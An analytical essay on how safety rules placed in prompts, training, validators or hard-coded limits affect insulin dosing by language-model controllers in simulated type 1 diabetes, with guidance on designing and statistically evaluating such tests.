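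In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on ordinary cases that doctors had referred to specialists for advice. For comparison, they included an imaginary adviser who never recommended anything. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. More than 80% of the systems' own severe errors were omissions. Doctors don't usually refer patients who need nothing, so these cases favour action. But a person with type 1 diabetes always needs some insulin, so zero is also a poor default for an insulin pump.

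Pausing insulin briefly does little harm. The nine-year-old in Luo and Zhu's case study needs 17.47 units a day. If half of that is background insulin, one 15-minute step at zero withholds about 0.09 units. By the 1800 rule, that eventually leaves glucose about 9 mg/dL higher than it would have been, and the controller can give the missing insulin later. One step at 4 U/h could lower glucose by about 100 mg/dL, and the controller can't take that insulin back. So pausing is a sensible response to doubt when a low is plausible.

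The harm grows with each additional zero dose. Sixteen in a row, which span four hours, would leave the same child's glucose about 150 mg/dL higher, at around the time when ketones can begin to appear. Luo and Zhu's return would barely change, because it is lenient on steady high glucose and ignores ketones. Even so, a preference for low doses during training lowered that return for one of their controllers trained on children.

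A developer could give the model a better option for when it is unsure. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that adding an explicit option to abstain made models abstain more safely on medical multiple-choice questions, while more advanced prompting brought little improvement. For a pump, the equivalent might be a reply that requests a blood glucose meter reading, as Claude Opus 5.5 could in DiabAgent, while continuing the patient's usual background rate.

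Whoever scores such a system has to count withheld treatment as a possible harm, but this kind of harm is easy to miss. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored harmful omissions separately from harmful advice in answers to difficult medical questions. One AI judge found no omission harm in 86.6% of the answers in which a more detailed evaluation had found some. Doctors using the same rubric as that judge agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rubric, which rates a refusal as nearly harmless if it refers the patient to help elsewhere. Similarly, every withheld dose would look safe in a log that counts only lows, as it does under the failure rate used by Healey and colleagues.

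### A condition or a plea?

A written caution can be a general plea to be careful, or it can be conditional, specifying when to be careful and, ideally, when to stop. *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of diagnosis over several turns, uses both. Its system prompt is "You are a careful clinician", and one version of the question lets the model abstain if the information is insufficient but limits that caution by adding "Do NOT abstain merely because the case is difficult". Afrasyab's evidence prompt and Luo and Zhu's rule for uncertain cases do not limit caution in the same way.

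The evidence comparing general cautions with specific conditions is indirect. Afrasyab's standard prompt already included an instruction to answer safely, and adding a condition to withhold firm advice changed the answers a great deal. But every prompt with that condition also included a request to review the evidence. No run left out the word "safely", so that instruction may also have had an effect. A general instruction to be sceptical did little in Mo and colleagues' altered drug trials, while guidelines with a target blood pressure curbed extreme overdosing in the sepsis study. These studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter, though they all suggest that specific conditions have more effect.

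A rule with a specific threshold can also withhold less insulin than a general caution. Suppose "be cautious with high doses" makes a model cut every dose for the nine-year-old by a fifth. The child then loses about 3.5 units a day, much of it after meals. If a rule instead stops insulin while glucose is below 80 mg/dL, and this happens for an hour a day, the child loses about 0.7 units at their average rate. The rule withholds insulin only when a low is close, and insulin resumes once glucose recovers.

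However, a conditional rule protects only against the danger it describes. The rule about 80 mg/dL would not have stopped any of the four stacked doses in the earlier example, while the general cut of a fifth would at least have made each dose smaller.

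## Should a safety rule sit in the prompt or in code around the model?

A rule such as "give no insulin below 80 mg/dL" is specific enough to write as one line of code, which enforces the rule whether or not the model follows it. But code can enforce only what a program can calculate from the data it has, so it cannot enforce a general caution about high doses.

Developers can also train a rule into the model, have a program send bad doses back, or have a numerical model choose among several proposals. The table compares these options.

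| Where the rule sits | What it guarantees | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing, though it can make bad doses less likely | A sentence, and data the model can interpret | The model ignores or misapplies it |
| Training | Acceptable average behaviour on cases like the training cases | Examples or a simulator, and new training for each change | New patients respond differently |
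| Validator that sends the dose back | No forbidden dose gets through, if the check is right and a fallback exists | A way to test a proposed dose | The check is wrong, or the model never passes it |
| Hard limit that replaces the dose | The pump obeys the rule exactly as coded | A correct reading and a safe replacement | The reading is wrong, or the rule misses the danger |
| Numerical model that picks a proposal | The dose is one the language model proposed | Outcome data from many patients | Its estimates are wrong, or every proposal is bad |

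### One rule in five places

Suppose a patient's glucose is 85 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. The rule is to give no insulin below 90 mg/dL, but the model tends to choose 1 U/h.

With the rule in the prompt, the model is more likely to answer 0 U/h but may still answer 1 U/h. Training has a similar effect without a reminder in the prompt, but raising the cut-off to 100 for one patient means training the model again. A validator compares the reading of 85 with the cut-off of 90, rejects the answer of 1 U/h and asks for another. It needs a fallback, because a model that repeats its mistake would otherwise leave the pump without a decision. The thermostat controller's code, for example, applied the right action after a fixed number of failures. A hard limit sets the rate to zero without requesting another answer. A numerical model that ranks proposals doesn't include the cut-off unless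 someone adds it, so without it the model will pick 1 U/h if it predicts a better outcome from that dose.

Even when safety rules are in code, three versions of much the same clinical idea would lead to three different treatments for this patient. Lops and colleagues' program would stop all insulin at this reading. The rule-based shield that Kwon and colleagues tested, which imitates commercial pumps, blocks boluses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, or below 100 and falling. Here it would block a bolus but let background insulin continue. The override layer in Sarkar's controller blocks boluses when glucose is near the low range and falling fast, for example below 100 and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. It would allow this dose unless the patient already had too much active insulin.

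Coded limits can also conflict. Besides stopping the pump below 90 mg/dL, Lops and colleagues cap the rate at 0.02 units a minute between 90 and 110 mg/dL, and at 0.10 units a minute for half an hour after a reading below 70. They also let the rate change by at most 0.03 units a minute from one three-minute step to the next. The stop has to take precedence over this limit on changes. If the code applied the limit last, a pump running at 0.30 units a minute would take half an hour to stop after glucose fell below 90.

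### What a hard stop does to virtual patients

Kwon and colleagues tested their rule-based shield with eight trained controllers, on virtual patients with type 1 diabetes not included in the training. With every controller, the shield reduced lows and increased highs, and the average risk index got worse. The table shows results for two of the controllers, along with results for a second shield that forecasts glucose. The paper reports lows and highs as event rates, so they do not add up to 100% with time in range.

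| Controller and shield | Time in range (%) | Lows (%) | Highs (%) | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, none | 81.7 | 12.4 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| CPO, rule-based | 82.7 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecasting | 86.9 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, none | 78.7 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, rule-based | 73.2 | 3.5 | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, forecasting | 85.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The rule-based shield withholds insulin, but that is only part of the reason for the extra highs. It also forces the patient to take carbohydrate when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and forces a correction dose of insulin when glucose is above 250 mg/dL and less than 2 units are still active. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a forced correction lowers glucose too far, the low triggers forced carbohydrate, and glucose climbs again. A shield that only withheld insulin might have caused fewer highs.

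Even in the runs without a shield, the simulator enforced a hard version of the simplest threshold rule by rejecting every bolus when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The eight controllers still had low-glucose rates of roughly 8 to 13%.

### Stopping the dose that causes the low

In the stacking example, a nine-year-old receives four one-unit doses in an hour, and glucose drops below 70 at minute 150. Most of the coded limits above would not have prevented this. The limits from Lops and colleagues would reduce the first dose from 1 unit to about 0.87 and allow the other three in full, because glucose stays above 110 until about minute 88. Starting from zero, they would allow the child's whole daily insulin, 17.47 units, within an hour if glucose readings stayed above 110. Lops and colleagues tested only adults, who need more insulin, but the limits do not adjust to the patient.

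Kwon and colleagues' shield would start blocking boluses at about minute 100, long after the last dose. Sarkar's rule about rapid drops in glucose would never apply, because glucose falls by less than 1 mg/dL a minute.

Sarkar's override layer also caps insulin on board, which works better. With a hypothetical cap of 1.5 units, the code would cut the second dose to 0.56 units and the total from 4 units to about 1.8. A minimum interval between doses would also help. Kwon and colleagues' simulator accepts at most one bolus an hour, so it would have rejected the last three doses.

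Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give a more general way to find the decisive moment. They borrow the idea of a safety filter from control engineering. It consists of a monitor that detects unsafe actions, a fallback policy that supplies safe ones, and a rule for switching between them. The monitor estimates how close the system will come to failure even if the controller does its best from now on:

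V = max over policies of (min over time of the distance to failure)

If V is negative, no policy can prevent the failure. For insulin, the distance to failure could be glucose minus 70. With the example's correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, it takes (164 − 70) ÷ 50 = 1.88 units to lower a child's glucose from 164 to 70. The second full dose brings the total to 2 units, so glucose will eventually fall below 70 even if the pump gives nothing more. This monitor would therefore intervene at minute 15.

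After the second dose, only carbohydrate can prevent the low, so a controller that can only change the insulin rate has no safe action left. Pandya and colleagues' main criticism of language model guardrails is that most only block bad outputs, but doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is when a car is heading for an obstacle. They tested their filters on simulated driving and online shopping, not medicine, but the criticism also applies to a pump that keeps delivering no insulin.

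Kwon and colleagues' forecasting shield is a version of this approach for insulin. It predicts the glucose curve for each likely dose and penalises doses whose curve falls below 80 mg/dL. Their guarantee is that a dose with a predicted minimum of 80 keeps true glucose at 70 or above, provided the forecast is at most 10 mg/dL too high. The guarantee holds 95% of the time if the forecast stays within that error 95% of the time.

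The shield therefore depends on accurate forecasts. In the main test, the root mean squared error was 4.4 mg/dL, which is small enough for a margin of 10. But in a separate test on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the average error was about 13 in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children. If those figures are also in mg/dL, the margin is far too small for children. Kwon and colleagues also switch the forecasts off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors made the shield overreact. Even so, the forecasting shield gave the best balance between low and high glucose in the table.

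### Training the rule in

The controllers in that study had already learned to respect a safety limit. The training method looks for the highest reward subject to a condition:

average total cost ≤ limit

Cost here measures risky glucose levels and excessive interventions. The condition applies to an average, so it allows individual failures, and it covers only the patients in the training set. Each controller trained on one virtual patient. When Kwon and colleagues tested them on nine others, seven of the eight controllers lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range. PPO-Lag's time in range fell from 85.3% to 75.2%.

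Training a language model can work well when the test cases resemble the training cases. In the sepsis study, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on worked examples that followed the treatment guidelines. They then had it practise on simulated patients, with a penalty for breaking the guidelines. Adherence rose from 78.0% to 98.0%, and extreme underdosing and overdosing together fell from 2.75% of decisions to 0.22%. The test patients came from the same hospital database as the training patients.

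OpenAI's o3 did nearly as well without this training. With access to the simulator and a guideline summary in its prompt, it reached 96.9% adherence and 0.33% extreme doses. For a developer with access to a strong model, a paragraph in the prompt may be a reasonable substitute for a training programme. Both models still departed from the guidelines in 2 to 3% of decisions, so neither approach made them a hard constraint.

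### Sending a dose back or picking another

*DIETS* (Zeng, Ji and Zhou, 2024) describes a validator for insulin doses. One neural network proposes eight doses for the next two hours, and another predicts the resulting glucose. If the prediction goes below 70 or above 180, the system prompts a language model to revise the doses. The prompt tells the model to act as a diabetes specialist and says that highs may need more insulin and lows less. The second network then checks the new doses, and the loop repeats until the predicted glucose stays within that range.

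The validator can therefore require more insulin as well as less. After a large meal, there may be no safe dose that keeps glucose below 180 mg/dL, and then the loop either never ends or pushes the dose too high. The predictions were off by 16 to 20 mg/dL on average, so when the predicted low is 80, the actual low could easily be 65. Zeng and colleagues tested the parts separately but not the whole loop, so we don't know whether the revisions made dosing safer.

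A simulator can also inform the model's choices without being able to reject a dose, as in the sepsis study. Access to the simulator alone slightly raised extreme overdosing in all three models that could query it, by 0.02 to 0.69 percentage points. Wu and colleagues think models without special training misread the simulated responses and choose actions that help in the short term. Adding the guideline summary brought overdosing below its original level in every model, so the written rules evidently helped in a way the simulator did not.

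Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, leave the final choice to a numerical model. They trained a language model to imitate clinicians, and it gives a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Software draws eight proposals from those probabilities. A separate model, trained on which patients survived, ranks the proposals, and the system returns the top one. The probability of ending up with action a is

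π(a) = F(a)^8 − F⁻(a)^8

where F(a) is the total probability of a and every action ranked below it, and F⁻(a) leaves out a itself. Suppose the language model proposes a dangerous dose 5% of the time. If the ranking model puts that dose last, the system returns it only when all eight proposals are the same, which practically never happens. If the ranking model mistakenly puts it first, the system returns it 34% of the time. Selection makes good judgement count for more, and bad judgement too.

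Pei and colleagues used records of 500 patients to estimate a value of 0.88 for their system and 0.67 for the clinicians, on a survival-based scale from −1 to 1. Adding the selection step also raised the score of a numerical model that imitates clinicians, so they attribute the gain to that step and not to the language model. At a second hospital, the system's advantage was only 0.06, and the confidence interval included zero. All these estimates come from old records, and no patient received the system's treatments.

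The ranking model also computes two value estimates for each of the eight proposed actions, and the system picks from those whose estimates roughly agree. If none qualify, it picks from all eight, so the check is a preference rather than a safety limit.

### What text can do and code can't

The best argument for prompts is that they can include information a glucose limit can't use. A clinician can write that a patient doesn't feel lows coming on, swims on Tuesdays, or has had trouble with leaking infusion sites. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals and acute stress can invalidate their forecasts, and a language model can use a sentence telling it about a meal. Changing the prompt also takes only a minute and needs no retraining.

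A controller makes the same kind of decision all day, so even a small failure rate can produce many errors. One line of code can keep insulin off at 60 mg/dL, so that safeguard should not depend on how a model interprets a sentence in its prompt.

But rules in code can also fail, for example when the sensor is wrong. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, readings can drift 10% too high or too low. With readings 10% too high, a cut-off of 90 takes effect only when true glucose drops below 82. When the sensor loses its signal, the simulator repeats the last value, so falling glucose looks flat and a rule that requires a fall never applies. A faulty sensor can also cause too much insulin to be withheld. If it is stuck at 85, Lops and colleagues' hard stop will withhold insulin for as long as the fault lasts, which could be long enough for ketones to appear. A hard stop should at least raise an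 alarm after a while.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, recommends using the language model as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets and limits, while a conventional controller makes the moment-to-moment decisions. It also recommends passing everything the model outputs through a safety filter. One reason is that language models are too slow for fast control loops, which hardly matters for insulin decisions several minutes apart. The other reason, that the models are random and make plausible-looking mistakes, applies fully to insulin dosing.

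This arrangement limits how much damage a mistake can do. If the model's setting is off by at most ε, and the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in that setting, the output is off by at most L × ε. For example, if the language model sets the glucose target 30 mg/dL too low and the correction factor is 50, the calculated correction is 0.6 units too large. That could matter to a child, but it is far less than the 30 units that Qwen2.5-7B calculated for the nine-year-old. Du and Chan present this reasoning as a template and report that formal stability proofs are mostly missing. For insulin, the arrangement seems a sensible way to use a language model's information about a patient's day without letting the model choose the dose.

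### What a good result says about the prompt

Many systems combine a language model with coded limits, and their results do not by themselves show that language models can dose safely. Lops and colleagues combined a PPO controller with a language model, Falcon-RW-1B, and each suggests a dose. The system averages the two doses, giving somewhat more weight to the language model when the PPO controller is uncertain, and then applies the safety limits. The table shows average results for ten virtual adults over 20 simulated days each.

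| Outcome | PPO controller alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (%) | 71.8 | 86.0 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL (%) | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL (%) | 25.5 | 10.6 |
| Insulin per day (units) | 49.6 | 56.9 |

This is not evidence about written rules. Lops and colleagues did not prompt the model with clinical guidance. They fine-tuned it on artificial examples whose doses came from one formula, plus random noise:

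dose = 0.05 × (glucose − 100), but never below zero

At 145 mg/dL, the formula gives 2.25 units. The model's input includes carbohydrate and the time of day, but the formula uses neither, and the input doesn't include insulin on board. If the model learned its examples well, it reproduces a calculation that takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Replacing the model with the formula would have shown whether the model contributed anything, but Lops and colleagues did not run that comparison.

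The combined system also gave 15% more insulin, and Lops and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the improvement. It can't account for all of it, because two of the adults gained about 20 points of time in range while receiving less insulin. Better timing probably helped as well. Despite the average improvement, one patient's time below 70 rose from 0.3% to 11.3%. The PPO controller was also a weak baseline, because it trained for only 16 simulated days, or 7,680 decisions, compared with 5 million for each of Kwon and colleagues' controllers.

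Sarkar's results are similarly hard to interpret. The controller, LLM-T1D, is a language model trained to copy a reinforcement-learning controller, with the override layer on top. If the model's explanation contradicts its dose, the system falls back to background insulin and alerts a person. Virtual adults spent 73.5% of the time with glucose in range under the better of two language models, against 69.1% under the controller it had copied. Failures, defined as glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, fell from 2.79% to 1.60%.

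Sarkar suggests that turning doses into words smooths out extreme doses. If the override layer ran only with the language models, it could explain the difference just as well. The layer didn't make the system safe by itself, since a conventional regimen with announced meals had a failure rate of only 0.35%.

Such results are weak evidence about a prompt, as an invented example shows. Two developers use the same model and the same code, which stops insulin when glucose is below 90, but different prompts. In 200 decisions below 90, the model proposes insulin 40 times with the first prompt and twice with the second. The code sets all 200 doses to zero. If the proposals are otherwise the same, the patients receive identical insulin and have identical time in range, even though the first prompt led to twenty times as many proposals to give insulin below 90.

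To compare the prompts, a developer has to log both the proposed and the delivered dose and count how often they differ. The developer should divide that count by the number of decisions in which the rule applied, because a model that keeps glucose at 200 all day will never trigger a low-glucose stop, even if it would break the rule when glucose fell. Wang and colleagues reported such a count for their thermostat as hints per decision.

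The insulin studies don't report how often the safety code overrode the model. Sarkar lists the rate of safety interventions as a measure but gives no figure. Lops and colleagues report that when their low-glucose stop took effect, insulin changed in the intended direction essentially every time. This is expected of code that sets the rate to zero, and it doesn't show how often the stop was triggered.

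## How would one test whether a rule changed the dose?

A good test starts with stored patient states. The model chooses a dose for each state with and without the rule, and the doses are not delivered, so each comparison uses the same state. The model then controls simulated patients under each prompt. Starting with a full simulation would make dose counts of little use, because a single different dose changes every later glucose reading and the model would soon face different situations under the two prompts.

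### Replaying the same decisions

Suppose a developer stores 600 states, 20 from each of SimGlucose's 30 patients. Each contains four hours of readings and insulin rates, in the format the model would receive. Ordinary runs include few readings below 70 mg/dL, so the developer should pick extra states with readings that low, along with states where a lot of earlier insulin is still active. A rule to stop insulin below 70 should change doses only in the low-glucose states, and a rule about accumulated insulin should change them mainly in the states with a lot of active insulin. If doses fall by the same fraction everywhere, the model has probably just become more reluctant to give insulin.

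*A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* describes such a comparison between two versions of a conventional dosing algorithm. Both versions ran on identical inputs from eight users of an open-source insulin system, 736,480 times in total, and the test version did not affect anyone's insulin. Depending on the part of the algorithm, the outputs differed in 0.01% to 1.22% of runs. The team then tested eight corrections to the insulin-on-board calculation one at a time, and one accounted for 99.7% of the differences in that part. In simulation, both versions kept glucose in range 84.9% of the time, so comparing time in range alone would not have revealed that the doses differed.

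A language model may also give different doses for the same state, so the developer needs several replies to each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much these help. With n states and K replies to each, the variance of the average is

variance = (V + σ² ÷ K) ÷ n

V is the variation between states, and σ² is the variation between replies to the same state. Extra replies reduce only the σ² term. In Miller's example, going from one reply per state to four halves the total variance, and even unlimited replies would reduce it by only two thirds. After a handful of replies per state, the developer gains more by adding states. With an open model that answers without written reasoning, the developer can read the probability of each dose directly and doesn't need to sample.

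Setting the temperature to 0 would also remove the randomness, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study. A temperature of 0 would also hide any change in the probabilities that leaves the most likely dose the same.

The developer tests both prompts on the same states, so they can subtract one dose from the other at each state and average the differences. A state that requires a lot of insulin requires it under both prompts, so much of the variation between states cancels out. If the doses under the two prompts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, pairing removes 90% of the variance of the difference.

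### Letting the doses act

Replay can't show whether patients do better, so the second stage is a closed loop, in which each dose affects the next reading. The patient, starting glucose, meals and sensor errors should be the same for both prompts. The simulator built by Li and colleagues saves all of these with its random seed, so researchers can test different controllers on the same simulated days.

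Average doses from this stage can be misleading because a rule that withholds insulin leaves glucose higher, which calls for more insulin later. The developer can separate the rule's direct effect from the effect of higher glucose by running the pump with one prompt and recording what the model would have given with the other. The table shows invented average rates in U/h.

| Prompt controlling the pump | Rate chosen with baseline prompt | Rate chosen with expert-rule prompt |
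|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Expert-rule | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Each run delivers its own prompt's doses, so the two runs reach different states. The rate is 0.72 U/h with the expert rules and 0.80 U/h without them, a fall of 0.08 U/h, or 10%. But in the states that arise with the rules, the rate without them would be 0.90 U/h, so the rules lower it by 0.18 U/h, or 20%. Comparing the two runs hides more than half of this reduction, because even without the rules, the rate is 0.10 U/h higher in those states than in the states of the other run.

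Comparing one run with the rule to one run without it is not enough to show that the rule changed the dose, because small differences can grow. In one replay with the conventional algorithm, a difference of less than 1 mg/dL in an intermediate value led one version to forecast a glucose level of 140 mg/dL and the other 223 mg/dL. The second version then gave extra insulin for a meal whose effect was already fading. If a language model sometimes chooses 2 U/h and sometimes 3 U/h, two runs with the same setup and prompt could diverge in the same way.

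### Crossing rules with reasoning

Luo and Zhu did not test step-by-step reasoning without the expert rules, so a repeat of their experiment needs to test the rules alone, the reasoning alone, both together, and neither. These results are invented.

| Prompt | Decisions below 70 mg/dL in which the model gave insulin (%) | Average rate above 180 mg/dL (U/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 2.0 |
| Rules | 8 | 1.6 |
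| Reasoning | 30 | 2.6 |
| Rules and reasoning | 18 | 2.5 |

For the average rate at high glucose, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Effect of the rules without reasoning: 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 U/h.
2. Effect of the rules with reasoning: 2.5 − 2.6 = −0.1 U/h.
3. Average effect of the rules: (−0.4 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = −0.25 U/h.
4. Effect of reasoning without the rules: 2.6 − 2.0 = +0.6 U/h.
5. Effect of reasoning with the rules: 2.5 − 1.6 = +0.9 U/h.
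6. Average effect of reasoning: (0.6 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = +0.75 U/h.
7. Interaction: −0.1 − (−0.4) = +0.3 U/h, which also equals 0.9 − 0.6.

The rules barely lower the dose when the model reasons. The average effect of −0.25 U/h doesn't describe the effect well either with or without reasoning, so it should be reported only alongside the four separate results.

The rules reduce the rate of forbidden doses by 12 percentage points both without reasoning (from 20% to 8%) and with it (from 30% to 18%), so the interaction is zero in percentage points. But the relative reduction is 60% without reasoning and 40% with it. Whether reasoning weakens the rules therefore depends on whether one compares absolute or relative reductions, which is another reason to publish all four rates.

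Interactions are also hard to measure. If all four combinations are equally noisy, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many patients.

### Controls for rival explanations

The dose can differ between the two prompts for reasons other than the clinical content of a rule. The table lists a control for each of the main reasons.

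| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove one rule at a time | A different rule caused the change |
| Replace the rules with irrelevant text of equal length | Any longer prompt has this effect |
| Move the threshold | The model would have stopped insulin there anyway |
| Multiply every baseline dose by a fixed fraction | The rules only made the model give less insulin |
| Give each patient a fixed basal rate | The score requires no decisions at all |
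| Apply the rule in code to the baseline doses | The rule has little to offer even when followed perfectly |

Removing rules one at a time can miss the effects of rules that overlap. The expert-rule prompt includes both an instruction to stop insulin when glucose is below 70 and advice to give a lower or zero dose when uncertain. If either is enough to stop the insulin, removing the other changes nothing, and both seem to have no effect. The developer should also add each rule to the baseline prompt by itself.

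The irrelevant text could explain how to store insulin and change a pump's battery. It should appear in the same place as the rules and contain no numbers that the model could mistake for glucose limits. If doses still fall, the prompt's length or official tone may be responsible. Afrasyab applied the same logic by keeping the headings fixed and changing the instruction beneath them.

To measure the threshold, the developer plots the average insulin rate against glucose and finds the glucose level at which the model stops giving insulin. Suppose that level is 74 mg/dL when the written threshold is 70, and 88 when it is 90. The written threshold has risen by 20 and the observed one by 14, a ratio of 0.7. This ratio estimates the rule's weight w, which is 1 when the model uses the written threshold and 0 when it keeps its own.

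The scaled doses are the most important control for the closed loop. The model chooses doses under the baseline prompt, and code multiplies each one by the same fraction, such as 0.9. The developer adjusts the fraction on separate patients until total insulin matches the total under the expert-rule prompt. If the scaled doses prevent as many lows and deaths as the expert rules do, the rules helped only by lowering the average dose. This could easily happen in adults, whose glucose stays under control with low doses, according to Luo and Zhu.

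The fixed basal rate ignores glucose completely, so a model that can't beat it has gained nothing from the glucose readings, whatever its prompt contains.

Applying the rule in code shows how much it can improve the results. Li and colleagues ran their standard dose calculator with and without coded rules for glucose trends, exercise, illness and device faults. The rules raised the overall score from 61.2 to 63.6 and time between 72 and 144 mg/dL from 33.8% to 38.4%, but reduced time below 70 by only about three minutes over three days. Nobody reported exercise or illness to the controllers in this test, so some of the rules had little chance to apply. If a written rule produces a similarly small gain, the model may well be following it.

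All these controls increase the risk of a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) puts the chance of at least one at about 26% for six independent tests at the usual 5% level. With ten tests it is 40%. The developer should choose one main comparison before running anything and apply a stricter standard to the others. Holm's method, which Afrasyab used for subgroups, requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05 ÷ m, the next below 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on.

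### What to report

The main result should be a table of doses by glucose band, for example below 54, 54 to 69, 70 to 89, 90 to 180 and above 180 mg/dL. For each band, the table should give the average rate, the share of zero doses and the number of decisions, with separate rows for low and high insulin on board. Without separate rows, a model that gives less when earlier insulin is still active could look the same as one that gives everybody slightly less.

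A test should separately count the insulin doses the model gives when glucose is below the threshold, and report how many decisions it made in that range. Otherwise, "three violations" could mean three in 10 decisions or three in 10,000. The test should also report the size of each dose, since 0.1 U/h at 68 mg/dL is a much smaller mistake than 4 U/h at 45 mg/dL.

The test should report time with glucose below 70 mg/dL together with time above 180 mg/dL, and it should report survival along with whether glucose was too low or too high in each failure.

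If code can change the dose, the report should include how often it did so and how much insulin it removed. Sarkar's safety layer reduces some doses to a cap and sets others to zero, and these need separate counts. Li and colleagues' simulator records each rejected command with the reason. In the leaking-pump case, for example, it rejected one of the 60 boluses because too little time had passed since the previous one.

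### Twelve patients are not 240

Luo and Zhu ran 20 episodes on each of 12 virtual patients, using four random seeds with five repeats each, and write that this gives "sufficient statistical power". But two episodes with the same patient resemble each other much more than episodes with different patients. If a rule helps one sensitive child, it will probably help that child in most of the 20 episodes, and those episodes are still evidence about only one patient.

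*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for this problem, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of episodes per patient and ρ is the correlation between episodes of the same patient. Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative.

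| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent episodes, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 23 |
| 1 | 20 | 12 |

Luo and Zhu don't report ρ. If it is 0.5, the true standard error is more than three times the one calculated by treating the 240 episodes as independent. Running more episodes would hardly help, because even an infinite number from these 12 patients would be equivalent to only 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 independent ones. Sarkar makes a similar mistake in claiming "exceptionally high statistical power" for 20 virtual patients with 100 scenarios each. With the same correlation, those 2,000 simulated days are equivalent to about 40 independent ones. Miller found the same problem in a reading test, where the standard error tripled after accounting for questions about the same passage.

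A bootstrap can handle this if it resamples patients instead of episodes:

1. For each patient, average the outcome over all episodes with each prompt, and subtract one average from the other. This gives 12 differences.
2. Draw 12 patients at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each drawn patient brings all of their episodes.
3. Average the 12 drawn differences.
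4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a bootstrap that draws whole groups this way. The developer can keep the mix of ages fixed by drawing four adults, four adolescents and four children each time.

Twelve patients is still a small sample. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Using all 30 SimGlucose patients would be an easy improvement, and a sign-flip test is another option. If the rule has no effect, each patient's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, and 12 patients have 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns whose average difference is at least as far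 from zero as the observed average. If all 12 patients improve, the p-value is 2 in 4,096, or about 0.05%, which would be convincing evidence of an effect in these virtual patients.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a model never breaks the low-glucose rule in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

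A failure rate just under 1% is therefore compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. The highest compatible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

A controller that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day. If it fails in 0.1% of them, independently, the chance of at least one failure in a day is

1 − 0.999⁹⁶ ≈ 9%

The chance of at least one failure over a week is 49%. If the failure rate is 1%, which the 300 trials without a failure could not rule out, the daily chance is 62%. Bringing the daily chance below 1% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, and showing a rate that low takes nearly 29,000 independent trials without a failure.

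These figures describe a failure that could happen at any decision, such as an absurdly large dose. A rule for readings below 70 applies much less often. If a patient has two such readings a day, a failure rate of 0.1% per reading gives a daily chance of failure of only 0.2%.

Real failures are also unlikely to be independent. A model that makes an error in one state will probably repeat it in the next, which looks almost the same. At the same average failure rate, wrong doses then fall on fewer days but come several in a row, which is more dangerous with insulin. Because consecutive states are so similar, 300 consecutive decisions (about three simulated days) are also much weaker evidence than 300 decisions from different patients. Replay helps because the developer can choose thousands of varied low-glucose states without waiting for them to occur.

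### What the simulator leaves out

SimGlucose is based on the 2008 version of the UVA/PADOVA simulator. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why that version models low glucose poorly. Its equations don't include the increase in insulin's effect as glucose falls into the low range, which makes simulated lows too mild. They also leave out glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it gets too low, which makes simulated lows too severe. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the 2008 version underestimates hypoglycaemia overall, so a rule that prevents lows might look less useful in SimGlucose than it would be for a person.

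Dalla Man and colleagues add that they validated both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor for a single meal only, and that results for several meals "would not be realistic". Luo and Zhu's patients eat during a 16-hour day. The review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the same meal produces the same glucose curve in these versions at breakfast, lunch or dinner. Many real people need more insulin around dawn. A language model that raised the morning dose for this reason would be making a mistake in SimGlucose, although a doctor might agree with the change. A 2017 version of the original simulator added this variation over the day.

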